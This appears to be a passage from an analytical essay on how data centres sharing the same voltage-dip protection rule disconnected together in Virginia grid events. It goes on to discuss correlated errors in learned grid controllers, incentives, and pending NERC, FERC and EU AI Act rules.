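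The repetition mattered because many data centres count voltage dips. A common control scheme tolerates two dips and moves the site to backup power at the third within a minute (NERC, 2025). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, attributes about 1,260 of the 1,500 MW lost in 2024 to the third dip. A test with a single dip, however deep, would not have reached that limit.

The scheme makes sense for the owner. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that the batteries only have to power the computers through a short disturbance or until a backup generator starts. After several dips, switching to the generator early is safer than risking empty batteries. The scheme is also the kind of fallback engineers recommend for learned controllers, because it works automatically and does not depend on the part that failed. In July 2026, this fallback protected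 the computers but disturbed the grid.

### When every site protects itself in the same way

The July 2026 event began when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a transmission line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed. About 24 seconds after the first fault, Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of data-centre load. Voltage rose because less power was flowing through the grid. Another 1,099 MW of load dropped off about a minute later.

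PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage that followed the first. Dominion's timeline suggests that further dips may have contributed, because two attempts to reconnect the line had failed in the preceding 15 seconds. The two losses add up to more than PJM's total of about 3,800 MW. Dominion calls its findings preliminary.

The grid suffered no serious harm. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 Hz, about twice the rise in 2024, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. Most of the load returned within half an hour, whereas the load that disconnected at the third dip in 2024 stayed off for hours. But Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres should not have disconnected after a fault that cleared normally.

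Losing one 50 MW site matters little to a grid carrying 100,000 MW. Suppose 76 such sites each have a 1% chance of disconnecting after a fault. The expected loss is 38 MW whether they act independently or all disconnect together. If they act independently, the probability of losing more than 250 MW is about one in 8,000. If they all follow the same rule and experience the same voltage dips, the grid has a 1% chance of losing 3,800 MW. Neither site-by-site checks nor the average loss would reveal this difference.

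Learned controllers could respond alike for reasons that are harder to see. Operators may buy the same software, train on the same weather records or use the same forecasting company. If ten operators each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 100 MW, their combined error has a standard deviation of 316 MW when the errors are independent, but 742 MW when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Even if each operator's uncertainty set is correct, a shared reserve sized for independent errors would be less than half as large as it should be in the correlated case.

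The Virginia events show that separately protected systems can respond together, but they are not evidence about errors in learned controllers. A preset rule moved the sites to backup power, and the owners could look up that rule and change it. In neural networks, a shared weakness may go unnoticed until unusual weather exposes it. But a supplier that discovers a fault in shared software can correct every copy at once.

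The problem affects more than one kind of load. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* describes a NERC review of cryptocurrency sites in Texas that cut their demand after transmission faults, although grid operators expected them to stay connected. PJM compares the data centres with wind and solar plants whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances.

A robust model can handle a shared response by treating the common cause as a single uncertain quantity, as with the faulty scale. To build such a model, the planner needs to know which sites share settings or software. Site owners and suppliers have that information and may consider it confidential.

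### Who pays and who can require it

Suppose that running a plant cautiously costs 15,000 dollars a day and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 10% chance each year of causing 100 million dollars of damage. Caution then costs about 5.5 million dollars a year and saves an average of 10 million. But the cost appears in every daily report, while 59% of five-year periods would pass without an accident even if the plant were run less cautiously. If the operator bears only 40% of the damage, caution saves the operator an average of 4 million a year, which is less than caution costs.

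Data-centre owners have an even weaker incentive. Staying connected through a third dip puts their own computers at greater risk, and most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. They may change their settings only if a rule or a contract requires it.

Grid companies had to report their progress on the recommendations in NERC's May 2026 alert but faced no penalty for ignoring them. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. FERC issued the order six days before the July event, not in response to it.

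*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes draft standards that apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. In May, NERC was still considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. Under the 50 MW threshold, 78 sites of 49 MW each would not have to register, even though together they could drop more load than the grid lost in July 2026.

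*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. The drafts NERC (2026) had published for comment cover studies before connection, modelling data, communication, coordination of protective equipment and recording of disturbances. In August, PJM said that this first phase would not require sites to stay connected through voltage dips, and that it expected such a requirement in 2027, at least two and a half years after the 2024 event. PJM has filed its own rules on the matter, which *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA) describes as a response to the July event.

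Regulators are also trying to make large users pay more of the costs they cause. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes proposals from six grid operators in response to FERC orders. Those orders were partly meant to stop other customers from paying for upgrades that a large user needs. Charging large users for these upgrades corrects the incentives for new lines and substations, but not for a site's behaviour during a fault.

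Liability could in principle cover that behaviour, because owners who must pay for the damage their sites cause have a reason to prevent it. But liability is hard to apply when many sites respond in the same way. In the example with 76 sites, losing any one of them would hardly have affected the grid, so each owner can argue that its site made no difference. Courts would need a way to divide the responsibility, and the amount owed could still exceed what some owners can pay.

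The EU AI Act imposes duties before any damage occurs. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems must withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves and their surroundings as far as possible, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

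These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act does not specify an uncertainty set or a maximum loss, so standards bodies and regulators will have to decide how much robustness is enough. A dispatch program that only reduces costs may not count as a safety component. The duties also apply to each system separately, so a company could show that its controller withstands faults without knowing how many neighbouring plants use the same one.

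### How far adoption could go

Operators can use a neural network that engineers can't fully verify if they surround it with limits, reserves and a tested backup, as operators of cooling plants already do. Several US grid operators buy reserves according to past forecast errors. A repair step or a dual bound adds very little computing time. Rules for new connections are easier to enforce than rules for existing sites, because an owner who wants power has a strong reason to comply.

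Texas offers an early test of such rules. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) writes that the first data centres built to the state's new standard are about to come online, and argues that firm rules need not slow the market. He runs ON.energy, which supplies the industry, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Completed sites would show that companies can meet the standard, but its effect on reliability will become clear only when those sites experience real faults. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wants any rules to reflect the equipment's technical limits and not single out one industry.

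Auditing remains an obstacle because large uncertainty sets are harder to check than the simple reserves and output limits operators use now. Updating a learned controller can also invalidate an error bound, so someone has to repeat the tests after each update.

The risks are also growing faster than the rules. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expects data centres to add 30,000 MW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030, roughly eight times the July loss. I therefore expect robust methods to spread mainly as limits around nominal optimizers, and full robust optimization to be used only for a few decisions where its benefits are easy to demonstrate. Those limits can work against known faults, but they will miss a weakness shared by many controllers unless someone tests the controllers together.
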